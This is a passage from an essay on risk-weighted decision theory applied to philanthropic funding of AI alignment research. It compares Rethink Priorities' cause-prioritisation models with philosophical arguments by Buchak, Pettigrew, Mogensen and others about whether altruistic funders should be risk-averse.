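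Her REU model has eight states of the world, one for each combination of answers to three questions: whether caged hens are suffering immensely, whether farmed shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future.

She also built three difference-making models. Two of them, difference-making REU and a version of weighted-linear utility (WLU), count existential-risk work as making a difference only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The third also counts lowering the probability of catastrophe as a difference, and gives extra weight to the most pessimistic estimates of the change in probability.

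### Scores under expected value and REU

Each score is a power of ten, so a project with a score of 3 does 1,000 units of good per $1,000. A project with a score of −3 is 1,000 units worse than doing nothing. The table shows scores from the November 2023 revision, and the last three columns assume moderate risk aversion. For difference-making REU, moderate means a k of about 1.54.

| Project | Expected value | REU | REU with strong ambiguity aversion | Difference-making REU |
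|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risky project | 5.0 | 4.3 | −4.2 | −5.3 |
| Long-term conservative project | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 | −3.8 |
| Near-term risky project | 3.2 | 2.3 | −2.2 | −3.3 |
| Near-term conservative project | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | −1.8 |
| Shrimp (ammonia) | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Caged hens | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mosquito nets | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Scores can be safely compared only within a column, because the units can differ between columns. The drop from 5.0 to 4.3 therefore does not by itself mean that the risky project has lost value. The first version of the study also truncated the scores to whole numbers. The long-term risky project had 5 under expected value, 4 under REU and −5 under difference-making REU. The conservative project had 4, 3 and −3, and the hen campaigns had 3, 3 and 2. Truncation made the risky project seem ten times as good as the conservative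 one under expected value, when the actual ratio is about 2.5.

That ratio is the same under REU, in both the near-term and the long-term versions, as the two-outcome model would predict.

Strong ambiguity aversion does separate the two projects. Duffy ran the model with many different values for the uncertain inputs, and an ambiguity-averse donor gives extra weight to the runs with the worst results. The risky project raises the danger in enough of those runs to get a negative score. The conservative project's score barely falls, and it remains about six times as good as the hen campaigns in the long-term version.

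### Why the lead over hen campaigns did not grow

The long-term risky project is about 80 times as good as the hen campaigns under expected value, but only about 16 times as good under REU. The near-term risky project is roughly as good as the campaigns under expected value and a sixth as good under REU. These results are puzzling, because REU should give extra weight to averting a catastrophe if the catastrophe is unlikely.

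The possibility of doing harm does not explain the fall. A companion Rethink Priorities study, also by Duffy, compares twelve scenarios for a $100 million project against existential risk. Two scenarios give the project the same potential to reduce risk and a 90% chance of having an effect, but the chance that the effect is good is 55% in the first and 90% in the second. REU lowers the first score by 0.8 and the second by 0.9. If the possibility of harm were responsible, the first score should have fallen much more, because that project is more likely to backfire.

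A high baseline risk could produce the fall, as it does for the pessimists in the two-outcome model, but with k = 1.54 the chance of avoiding catastrophe would have to be about 2% for the multiplier to drop to a fifth. Risk accumulating over many millennia cannot be the main reason either, because the companion study counts only the next 120 to 180 years and shows a similar fall.

The ranking of states explains why the hen campaigns keep their score. Hens suffer in states that make up about nine tenths of the probability, so relieving them is close to a sure gain. The campaigns' multiplier with k = 1.54 is at most about 1.08, an increase too small to show up reliably in a score given to one decimal place. The ranking also weakens the advantage of existential-risk work. If states are ranked first by whether animals suffer, a catastrophe without animal suffering ranks above survival with it,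 so catastrophes no longer all lie at the bottom. For a rare catastrophe, this lowers the multiplier from about 1.5 to about 1.2, but it cannot lower it below 1.

So neither the ranking nor a plausible baseline risk explains the fall to a fifth. The shrimp programme's value relative to nets also falls, to about a third, which raises the same problem. The programme relieves suffering that may or may not exist, and under a convex risk function such relief should be worth at least as much, relative to a sure gain, as it is under expected value.

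The most likely explanation is that the first two columns differ in more than their attitude to risk. The companion study by Rethink Priorities mentions a risk-neutral baseline inside the REU model, which may not match the separate estimate of expected value. The study also concludes that concern about the worst outcomes raises the value of existential-risk work relative to other causes. Its table contradicts this if one compares the REU scores with the expected-value scores, but the conclusion could be correct relative to the REU model's baseline. This explanation is an inference from the published scores, but if it is right, those scores are poor evidence that risk aversion about outcomes counts against work on existential risk.

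### Why the difference-making scores turn negative

A project that might achieve nothing but cannot do harm never gets a negative score under difference-making REU. Duffy's example is a campaign for road-safety laws that has a 24% chance of success and about the same expected value as nets. With k = 1.54, the campaign's score is 0.24⁰·⁵⁴, or about 46%, of its expected value. Rethink Priorities reports that low to moderate risk aversion of this kind reduces the campaign's relative value by at least half.

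The existential-risk projects score below zero because they might cause a catastrophe. Suppose a project has a 30-in-a-million chance of averting one and a 1-in-a-million chance of causing one, which is close to the odds in one of the safer scenarios in the companion study. The project's expected value is 29 millionths of the value of avoiding a catastrophe. With k = 1.54, the chance of success has a weight of only 0.11 millionths, while the chance of harm has a weight of 1.54 millionths. The project's risk-weighted value is therefore about −1.4 millionths, so the donor would rather do nothing.

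In general, a project with a small chance p of averting a catastrophe keeps a positive value only if its chance of causing one is below about

pᵏ / k.

If a project's chance of averting a catastrophe is p = 30 in a million and k = 1.54, its chance of causing one must be below 0.07 in a million. The project must therefore be more than 400 times as likely to avert a catastrophe as to cause one. Few people working on alignment could show that their project meets this standard. Research that improves understanding of AI systems may also help somebody build more dangerous ones.

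WLU scores the long-term risky project at −5.4 and the conservative one at −3.8, nearly the same as difference-making REU. The third model is more lenient because it counts reducing the probability as a benefit. Under it, the conservative project scores 4.6 with mild ambiguity aversion and 4.4 with strong aversion, while the risky project falls from 3.7 to −5.1.

Slight risk aversion is enough to produce the negative scores. Rethink Priorities reports that, under difference-making REU, someone would fund none of the existential-risk projects if they needed at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people to give up saving 10 for certain. That threshold implies a k of 1.31, which most people would regard as only slightly cautious.

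This threshold depends on the assumed chance of harm. The value of the project with odds of 30 to 1 turns negative at a k of about 1.30, almost exactly the k implied by the 3% answer. If the project's chance of causing a catastrophe were ten times smaller, its value would stay positive until k reached about 1.51, which corresponds to a required chance of 4.7%. Nobody can measure a backfire risk of one in a million or distinguish it from one in ten million.

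In the companion study, scores at the 3% level depend heavily on whether any effect is likely to be good or harmful. In one scenario, a project has a 20% chance of affecting the risk, and any effect is 45% likely to be harmful. The project averts 6,320 DALYs per $1,000 in expectation, about 330 times as many as nets, but scores −3.5 under difference-making REU. In another scenario, the expected value is only about a third higher, at 8,525 DALYs per $1,000, but any effect is 90% likely to be good, and the project scores 2.6.

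### How much risk reduction money buys

Rethink Priorities' companion study measures the effect of spending in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A project that lowers existential risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion is roughly ten times as cost-effective as bed nets for a risk-neutral donor who counts only people alive over the next few generations.

Judging by these figures, a q of 0.01 seems very optimistic for a small grant. With m at 0.8, it lowers the risk by 20 basis points, so a $10 million grant that achieved this would have a rate of 2,000 basis points per $1 billion. Duffy's most generous scenario, which she calls implausible, has an expected rate of 567. A scenario she considers possible but not conservative has a rate of 7.2, which implies a q of about 36 in a million for a $10 million grant at m = 0.8.

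At that rate, the project is still about 44 times as good as nets in expectation, so a risk-neutral funder has a strong case for it, and an optimist who is risk-averse about outcomes has a stronger one. But with k = 2, difference-making REU favoured a $10 million moonshot over nets only if q exceeded 0.0025, about 70 times that rate. The two kinds of risk aversion therefore diverge more with Duffy's estimates than with a q of 0.01.

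Her scenarios cover existential risk from every source, and a neglected line of alignment research might do better than the average project. The comparison also assumes that $10 million achieves a hundredth of what $1 billion would. But a research programme may need a minimum amount of money to achieve anything, or may produce most of its useful results with the first few grants.

### Guesses and omissions

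Duffy acknowledges that many of the inputs are guesses. Some of them affect the results more than the attitude to risk does. Changing the duration of the benefit from centuries to tens of thousands of years multiplies the expected value of the existential-risk projects by about 60. In a discussion of a later model by Rethink Priorities, Duffy said she had based the reasonable levels of risk aversion on her own intuition and a Twitter poll.

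The companion study also makes some assumptions that favour existential-risk work. It assumes that every scenario is good in expectation, and that a project that backfires does at most as much harm as a successful one does good. An alignment project that sped up dangerous AI development could violate both assumptions. Other assumptions, such as small downside risks for health and animal charities, favour the rival causes.

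Neither study includes futures worse than extinction, although Rethink Priorities mentions suffering risks as a possible extension. The omission affects the REU scores most. In Duffy's eight states, a catastrophe can only destroy the value of the future, so Pettigrew's objection cannot arise.

The models also leave out diminishing returns, so they cannot represent the argument that money achieves most in neglected research. Duffy limits her results to small amounts of spending at one time. She also counts only the direct effects of each project, so the negative results and practical warnings that a failed moonshot might produce would have no value in her model.

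For alignment funders, the main limitation is that neither study separates research agendas by the scenarios in which they pay off. The risky project is less likely to have an effect than the conservative one, but it doesn't help specifically when the conservative one fails. This affects estimates of how much each project adds to the total probability of a good outcome. The model also doesn't include anything like a fallback that makes an AI catastrophe less bad.

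### Later models and portfolio tools

In late 2023, Rethink Priorities released a model that lets users change its assumptions, with templates for a small AI-misalignment project and a very large one. One reader asked why the large project was more likely to fail. The developers agreed that the assumption looked wrong and encouraged users to adjust it. They said all the default values were a starting point and should be taken lightly.

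The 2023 results also changed how Rethink Priorities makes its own decisions. In an essay, Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford announced that the organisation would keep calculating expected value but would also use REU and WLU. They argued that each rule violates some plausible principle, and that a person would need to be unreasonably confident in one rule, possibly above 90%, to ignore the others. Their rule of thumb is to spread bets across the options. Their reason for dividing money differs from Buchak's because it comes from doubt about which decision rule is correct. This doubt could lead a funder to support both a moonshot and mosquito nets, even if following any single rule would mean giving everything to one of them.

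A Portfolio Builder Tool followed in 2024 and included difference-making risk aversion among its decision rules. In 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund and Donor Compass. The Cross-Cause Fund divides donations among existing funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, while Donor Compass suggests a division based on a donor's own views. The underlying model combines 14 worldviews, each with its own moral weights, attitude to risk and concern for the distant future. Unlike the 2023 study, it includes diminishing returns for each fund.

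The model reduces the estimated effectiveness of work outside AI by 40%, because advanced AI could make that work obsolete or cut its benefits short. The organisation chose this figure after informally asking several people. One reader thought 46% was too much to give to animal welfare when AI is advancing so fast. Marcus Davis replied that raising the discount to 90% would not send much more money to AI work, partly because only donors with certain attitudes to risk will accept longer-shot bets. The allocation therefore depends on which attitudes to risk the model includes.

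Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* lists those attitudes, which do not include REU. One profile multiplies the value of every harmful outcome by five. Under that profile, the project with odds of 30 to 1 has a value of 30 − 5 = 25 millionths, so it easily passes the test it fails under difference-making REU with k = 1.54. Another profile discounts optimistic scenarios, giving full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, about 1% of full weight at the 99th, and none from the 99.9th upwards.

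The second profile would give almost no weight to a moonshot's success. At m = 0.8 and q = 0.01, success lies in the top 0.2% of outcomes, where the weight is below a thousandth. The same applies to a mainstream project with the same chance of averting disaster. The profile is meant to guard against inflated estimates, but a funder who applied it to the outcomes of an alignment grant would almost entirely ignore the success that justifies the grant, even if her probability estimate were exactly right.

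The 2026 model also evaluates whole funds, not research agendas, so a fund that supports both mainstream work and moonshots gets a single score. A donor who wants to favour research for hard worlds still has to make her own estimates of its q and its chance of making matters worse.

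## Whether altruistic funders should be risk-averse about outcomes

Rethink Priorities' tools let donors choose their own attitude to risk. But a donor who funds alignment research is gambling with billions of other people's lives, and it is not obvious that she should use her own attitude. Some philosophers argue that she may be risk-averse on other people's behalf, some that she must be, and others that she should maximise expected utility regardless of anyone's attitude to risk.

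### Why risk aversion might be permissible

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) compares two careers. A student has a 0.99 chance of succeeding as a lawyer, an outcome worth 1 to her, and a 0.1 chance of succeeding as a musician, an outcome worth 10. Failure in either career is worth 0. Expected utility favours music school, by 1 to 0.99. With k = 2, law school is worth 0.98 and music school 0.10, and law school would still rank higher if musical success were worth 90.

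Buchak thinks both choices are reasonable. People want to keep bad scenarios from being too bad or too likely, and they also want a chance of something very good. She holds that no argument can show how to trade these aims against each other. But it would be unreasonable to choose law given a 0.98 chance of success in music, or to choose music given a 0.001 chance. Between such extremes, two funders who agree on m, q and every utility can value a moonshot differently without either being mistaken.

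Pettigrew applies risk-sensitive decision theory to ethics. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by their total well-being, but it does not settle how to choose when an act's outcome is uncertain. Utilitarians usually choose by expected utility because they take it to be the correct theory of rational choice. If rationality permits other attitudes to risk, they need another reason to insist on risk neutrality. In the simplest version of Pettigrew's view, a funder uses the same risk function for moral value as she does for her own utility.

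Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that a person may be cautious with her own welfare, but when she chooses between gambles with other people's welfare, she should maximise its expected value. Buchak also distinguishes choosing for others from choosing for oneself, but draws the opposite conclusion.

### The Risk Principle

Suppose an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would completely relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave moderate pain from a spasm and mild pain from a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks that someone who does not know the acquaintance's attitude to risk should apply ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Her Risk Principle generalises this by requiring anyone who chooses for another person to use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise the most risk-averse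 attitude that is reasonable.

She argues that if most people like chocolate ice cream, that is a good reason to buy chocolate for someone whose preference you don't know. But if most people would take a certain risk and a sizeable minority would refuse it, she thinks the majority's willingness is not a good enough reason to impose the risk on someone whose attitude you don't know. Nobody knows future people's attitudes to risk, so she concludes that decisions that mainly affect them should be very risk-averse. On climate change, she would accept very costly limits on human activity to reduce even a fairly small risk of disaster.

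It is hard to say how risk-averse a reasonable person can be. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) reports that Buchak puts the limit close to the point where the worse half of outcomes matters five times as much as the better half. At that point r(0.5) is 1/6, so a power function would have a k of about 2.6. A moonshot with q = 0.01 would then have a risk multiplier of 1.82 at m = 0.8, 0.39 at m = 0.3 and 0.03 at m = 0.05. In the last case, where the funder is nearly certain of disaster, a principle intended to protect future people would make her disregard 97% of the moonshot's expected value.

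Buchak's climate policy avoids this difficulty, partly because in her simple model the precautions make the world worse only if no climate disaster occurs. Risk aversion in that model always favours giving up some value in good worlds to make disaster less likely. Suppose a policy raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 0.9 to 0.95. Under expected utility, the policy is worthwhile if it reduces the value of the good outcome by less than 5.3%. With k = 2.6, the limit is 13%. The moonshot's multiplier, by contrast, compares the moonshot with a benefit that people receive even if disaster follows.

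### From one person to a group

Buchak states her principle for choices that affect one person. Pettigrew extends it to groups with the example of eight mountaineers roped together. Their leader must decide, with no time to consult the others, whether to attempt a treacherous section on the way to the summit. If she falls, they will all fall and be seriously injured. She knows they all assign the same values to reaching the summit, descending safely and being injured. But three are risk-averse enough to want to go down, and the other five want to go on.

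Pettigrew thinks she should go down. He concludes that someone who chooses for a group should combine its members' attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the more risk-averse ones. One method is to take a weighted average of their risk functions. Suppose the summit is worth 1, a safe descent 0.65 and injury 0, and the chance of reaching the summit is 0.8. If five members are risk-neutral and three have k = 3, going on is worth 0.69 with equal weights, so the group should continue. If each cautious member counts twice, going on is worth 0.64, so the group should turn back.

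Pettigrew also relaxes the principle. As Buchak states it, a one-in-a-million chance that your acquaintance would refuse a risk is enough to forbid taking it for him. Pettigrew would consider how likely each attitude to risk is, while still giving more weight to the cautious ones. He would not let the most cautious members of a society decide for everyone, so a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people think the dangers outweigh the benefits. He applies the principle only where someone could suffer harm. On his view, when choosing a holiday for yourself and a cautious friend, you may pick Bucharest, which will be either good or wonderful, over Budapest, which is certain to be very good.

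Most people seem to be risk-averse, so on this view even a risk-neutral funder has to choose with a risk-averse function. Pettigrew uses this step to reach the stronger version of his argument about extinction, which applies to everyone. But for a moonshot, averaging across people's risk attitudes makes risk aversion less extreme. Suppose a fifth of people are risk-neutral and the rest have k = 2. With equal weights, the multiplier is 1.48 at m = 0.8 and 0.29 at m = 0.05, compared with 1.60 and 0.11 if everyone had k = 2. Giving risk-averse people extra weight moves the multipliers back towards the k = 2 figures.

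### The sure-thing principle and inconsistent plans

Some philosophers reject REU for all choices, including selfish ones, because it violates the sure-thing principle. This principle holds that if two options have the same result in some state, that result should not affect the choice between them. Equal terms cancel out under expected utility but may not under REU, as the Allais choices showed, because a shared result can change how the other results rank.

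The violation can lead a funder to make plans she will not want to carry out. The funder in the earlier case has k = 2 and values a moonshot with q = 0.01 less once she learns that superhuman AI is coming. At first, she assigns a 0.5 chance to nobody building it, and a 0.1 chance to mainstream methods sufficing if somebody does. Suppose she could instead fund a relief programme for people who lose their jobs to AI. The programme adds 0.004 to the value of every future with superhuman AI, including those that end in disaster. If nobody builds it, neither project changes anything.

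| | Moonshot | Relief programme |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain now | 0.0045 | 0.0020 |
| Expected gain once she knows superhuman AI is coming | 0.0090 | 0.0040 |
| REU gain now | 0.0050 | 0.0028 |
| REU gain once she knows superhuman AI is coming | 0.0019 | 0.0040 |

A risk-averse funder who is asked today what she wants to fund if superhuman AI is coming will choose the moonshot. Once she learns that it is coming, she will prefer the relief programme. A risk-neutral funder prefers the moonshot both times.

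She can avoid the inconsistency by sticking to her plan, perhaps by signing a long-term grant now. But once the news arrives, she will regret being bound by the plan. If she can't bind herself, she has a reason to avoid the news until she has spent the money, and would give up about 0.002 in value to do so, although the information is free and relevant. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note that REU is known for this, and that Buchak defends it on the ground that free information can be misleading. That defence is hard to apply here, because the news settles for certain whether superhuman AI is coming.

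Pettigrew once took the other side of this dispute. He and Rachael Briggs argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, and Briggs added that REU deprives people of a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak maintains that these arguments fail. The loss of simplicity does matter in alignment, though. A risk-neutral funder comparing two projects for hard worlds can ignore m, since both matter only if mainstream methods fail, but a funder who uses REU needs to know m even to compare a moonshot with a fallback.

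### Whether other people's attitudes should count

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh question the Risk Principle itself. A person's attitude to risk might be only her own judgement about how to pursue her goals. If so, they see little reason for anyone except elected representatives and legal proxies to defer to it. Alternatively, her attitude might reflect what is in her interest. They argue that this is also a problem, using an example in which two people can each receive a small benefit, a large one or nothing.

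| | Probability 1% | Probability 1% | Probability 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, Carla | Small | Small | Small |
| First policy, Dev | Large | Nothing | Nothing |
| Second policy, Carla | Large | Nothing | Small |
| Second policy, Dev | Small | Small | Nothing |

(Kowalczyk and Venkatesh call the two people Ann and Bob, but Pettigrew uses those names for a different pair.) If the small benefit is worth 1 and the large one 5, and both people have k = 2, both prefer the first policy. Carla values the first policy at 1 and the second at 0.98, while Dev values them at 0.0005 and 0.0004. Yet in every column the policies provide the same benefits and differ only in who gets them. An impartial policymaker would therefore seem to have no reason to prefer the first policy, and could hardly justify making a third person worse off to get it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the most promising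 answer is that attitudes to risk do not reflect people's interests. One could instead say that impartiality concerns the pattern of people's prospects rather than the benefits they end up with, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find both kinds of impartiality plausible.

They also object to giving cautious people extra weight. Buchak admits that this treats complaints about too much risk as more serious than complaints about too little, and that it rests mainly on our intuitions about cases. A more even-handed rule could average all reasonable attitudes to risk, or rank one option above another only when every reasonable attitude agrees.

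The mountaineering example may not support Pettigrew's principle either. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that the leader should go down because people should not expose others to a significant risk of harm without their consent. This would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know his attitude to risk. With AI, a duty like this applies most directly to the companies building dangerous systems. It gives less guidance to a funder choosing between two ways of making those systems safer, unless one of them could backfire.

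### When a choice determines who will exist

Future people raise a further problem because present choices affect which people will exist and what their attitudes to risk will be. In another of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The earlier child would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up risk-averse. The later child would certainly have a satisfied life, and would grow up risk-seeking. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have had the other one.

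A natural solution is to judge each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist if it were chosen, but this can favor the option with worse prospects. Suppose a mother is choosing between the suburbs and the city, and her child will have an even chance of happiness or unhappiness in either place. A child born in the suburbs would become risk-averse, and a different child born in the city would become risk-seeking. Life in the suburbs is slightly better however things turn out, so the city child's prospects are worse. But they may look better by that child's own standards, in which case, under this solution, she should move to the city.

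If an alignment moonshot succeeds, generations will exist that otherwise would not have, and advanced AI might influence how they feel about risk. Pettigrew's partial answer is that one should refuse a risk if every population that might exist would refuse it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition will often hold, and even if all the possible populations are risk-averse, the puzzles come back if some are more risk-averse than others. The objection is much weaker for a funder who counts only people alive today, because those people exist whatever she funds and already have their attitudes to risk.

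### Overriding what everyone prefers

Applying REU to the total welfare of a group can go against what every member wants. Pettigrew gives the example of Ann, who is risk-neutral, and Bob, who is slightly risk-averse (k = 1.4). Someone must choose between two options for them, and a fair coin decides the result.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A, Ann | 12 | −8 |
| Option A, Bob | 0 | 0 |
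| Option A, total | 12 | −8 |
| Option B, Ann | 1 | 1 |
| Option B, Bob | 12 | −8 |
| Option B, total | 13 | −7 |

Ann prefers A because the gamble has an expected utility of 2 for her and B gives her only 1. Bob also prefers A, because he values the gamble at about −0.42 and A leaves him at 0. But B has the higher total on heads and on tails, so REU applied to the total favours B.

Pettigrew replies that expected total utility also favours B, as does any plausible theory that measures outcomes by total welfare. The conflict arises because Ann and Bob have different attitudes to risk. Different beliefs about probabilities can cause the same kind of conflict, so it is no reason to prefer expected utility to REU.

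Mogensen raises a related objection, which this reply does not answer. An earlier version of his paper, Mogensen (2022), illustrates it with a choice between giving Afryea and Beom-seok a welfare of 5 each and tossing a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. With k = 2, each values the toss at 2.75, so both prefer 5 for certain. But the toss always produces a total of 11 instead of 10, so REU applied to the total recommends the toss. Mogensen objects that the Risk Principle rests on respect for people's attitudes, and someone who respected their attitudes would not toss the coin. She would calculate each person's REU first and then combine the results. That method can recommend an option with a worse outcome in every state, so a utilitarian cannot use it.

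Pettigrew answers in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that a decision-maker needs to justify her risk function to the people affected, but not the choice that results from it. Utilitarianism fixes the value of outcomes but leaves the attitude to risk open, so she can take that attitude from the people affected. If they object that they all preferred another option, she can say that each of them considered only their own welfare, while she considered everyone's. Mogensen replies that any duty to consult people's attitudes must come from something other than the pursuit of good outcomes. If that duty comes from respect, he finds it implausible that respect would allow her to ignore what they all prefer.

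### Populations that vary

Mogensen then argues that his own method of combining attitudes fails for the long-term future. Calculating someone's REU requires knowing their welfare in every possible outcome, but people have no welfare in outcomes where they don't exist. A funder could count only people who are certain to exist, but then respect for attitudes to risk would have almost no bearing on the long-term future. She could instead give nonexistent people a welfare of zero, but Mogensen finds this as hard to believe as the idea that logic has a temperature.

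A more promising approach is to calculate each person's REU assuming a certain population exists, add up the results for that population, and then apply REU again across all the possible populations. Timothy Luke Williamson gave an example that shows a problem with this approach. It has three equally likely states, everyone has k = 2, and a dash means that the person never exists.

| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
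|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | – or 1 |

If Csaba does not exist in state 3, each state has a different population. The totals are 4, 10 and 10, and the procedure gives 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. If he does exist there, with a life worth living, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so the procedure first combines each person's prospects across those two states. Afryea and Beom-seok each get 2.5 and Csaba gets 0.25. The final value falls to 4.56, although the only change is an extra life worth living. It falls because grouping states before the final calculation can change the answer REU gives. Mogensen concludes that no known method both respects people's attitudes and works when the population varies.

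Part of this dispute does not matter for an AI disaster that would kill everyone, if the funder counts only people alive today. Suppose that each person has a utility of 1 if things go well and 0 if they do not, and that things go well with probability s. A person with risk function r then has an REU of r(s). Adding these up for everyone gives the same result as Pettigrew's method with an equally weighted average of their risk functions. The two methods can give different results when some people win while others lose, as in the coin toss.

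### Whether risk aversion fades in the long run

Buchak accepts that differences in attitude to risk matter most in one-off choices. In her example, a person can take $4 for certain or toss a coin for $10 or nothing. If the person's utility is proportional to money and k = 2, they value a single toss at $2.50 and take the $4. If they must choose between a series of tosses and an equal number of certain $4 payments, they value each toss at $4.12 in a series of 10 and $4.72 in a series of 100, close to its average of $5. They should prefer the gamble when the series has at least eight tosses.

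Johanna Thoma objects to risk-weighted expected utility theory (REU) in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019). On common assumptions, rational people assess whole courses of action rather than each choice by itself. REU would then recommend nearly the same choices as expected utility theory, so it would hardly be an alternative to it. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *Can Risk Aversion Survive the Long Run?* that such objections do not defeat the theories that allow risk aversion.

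Whoever is right about life in general, the objection depends on there being many largely independent risks, but an AI disaster happens to everyone at once or to no one. To see how much this matters, imagine a thousand separate civilisations, each with an independent 0.8 chance of a good outcome. With k = 2, a project that raised each chance to 0.802 would have a multiplier of about 1.01, compared with 1.60 for one civilisation. If the project raised each chance from 0.05 to 0.0595, the multiplier would be about 0.97, compared with 0.11 for one civilisation.

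A foundation that makes hundreds of grants in global health can expect its results to average out. Funding many long-shot alignment projects does not have the same effect. Their scientific successes might be independent, but the projects all help only if mainstream methods fail, and they all aim to lower the probability of the same disaster.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney's argument applies even to a single choice. If there is enough background uncertainty to make the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant, a risk-averse funder whose risk function r is increasing must also choose it.

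Risk aversion fades because background uncertainty changes where the futures that a moonshot rescues fall in the ranking of possible futures. Without that uncertainty, these futures all enter the ranking at one place, and their weight depends on how likely disaster is. A large independent source of good and bad fortune spreads them across the whole ranking, where the average weight is the same as under expected utility.

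The next table shows the multiplier for k = 2 and q = 0.01 when the independent uncertainty has a bell-shaped distribution. The spread is the standard deviation of that distribution divided by the gap in value between disaster and the good outcome.

| Spread of the independent uncertainty | m = 0.8 | m = 0.3 | m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| A tenth of the gap | 1.53 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
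| Equal to the gap | 1.16 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Ten times the gap | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

If the spread is as large as the gap, most of the optimist's bonus and the pessimist's discount disappear. But few of a funder's uncertainties are both that large and unrelated to AI. One possible example is the amount of happiness and suffering elsewhere in the universe, if she counts it and AI from Earth could not affect it.

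Uncertainty about humanity's own future works differently, because it matters only if humanity survives. Suppose the good outcome is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1.5, and disaster is still worth 0. With k = 2, every multiplier then falls by a quarter, to 1.20 at m = 0.8 and 0.08 at m = 0.05, so the pessimist's discount grows. A funder who cares mainly about what happens to humanity therefore cannot rely on background uncertainty to make her nearly risk-neutral.

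### What an undecided funder can conclude

None of these arguments settles whether an altruist should use expected utility or REU, but in many choices she does not need to know. The following table assumes a small moonshot, a convex and increasing r, and no outcome worse than extinction. An optimist here has an s above the break-even point for her risk function, and a pessimist has an s below it.

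| Alternative to the moonshot | If expected utility favours the moonshot | If expected utility favours the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream work that leads to the same good outcome | REU agrees | REU agrees |
| Improving worlds that go well | REU agrees | REU may disagree |
| Sure gain, for an optimist | REU agrees | REU may disagree |
| Sure gain, for a pessimist | REU may disagree | REU agrees |
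| Reliable fallback | REU may disagree | REU agrees |

Someone choosing between a moonshot and mainstream safety work can therefore focus on which raises s more. For a pessimist choosing between a moonshot and a sure gain, the two rules still agree if the moonshot's expected advantage is large enough. At m = 0.05, the moonshot's expected value must be about 9 times the sure gain if k = 2, and about 39 times if k = 2.6, the limit of what Buchak considers reasonable.

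A $10 million grant with a q of 0.01 easily passes that test against mosquito nets. Even if q were 36 in a million, as one of Duffy's scenarios implied, the grant would save about 270,000 lives in expectation at m = 0.05. With k = 2.6, that is worth about as much as saving 6,000 lives for certain, still three times as many as the nets would save.

When the rules disagree, a funder could weight each by how likely she thinks it is to be correct. Expected utility and REU are easier to compare than most rival theories because they give a sure gain the same value. If she thinks the two are equally likely to be correct and sets k = 2, her multiplier is 1.30 at m = 0.8 and 0.55 at m = 0.05. Not everyone accepts this method, and Davis and Wildeford would rather diversify. But under it, a funder who gives expected utility a 20% chance of being correct values the moonshot at no less than a fifth of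 its expected value, however risk-averse her version of REU is and however likely she thinks disaster is.
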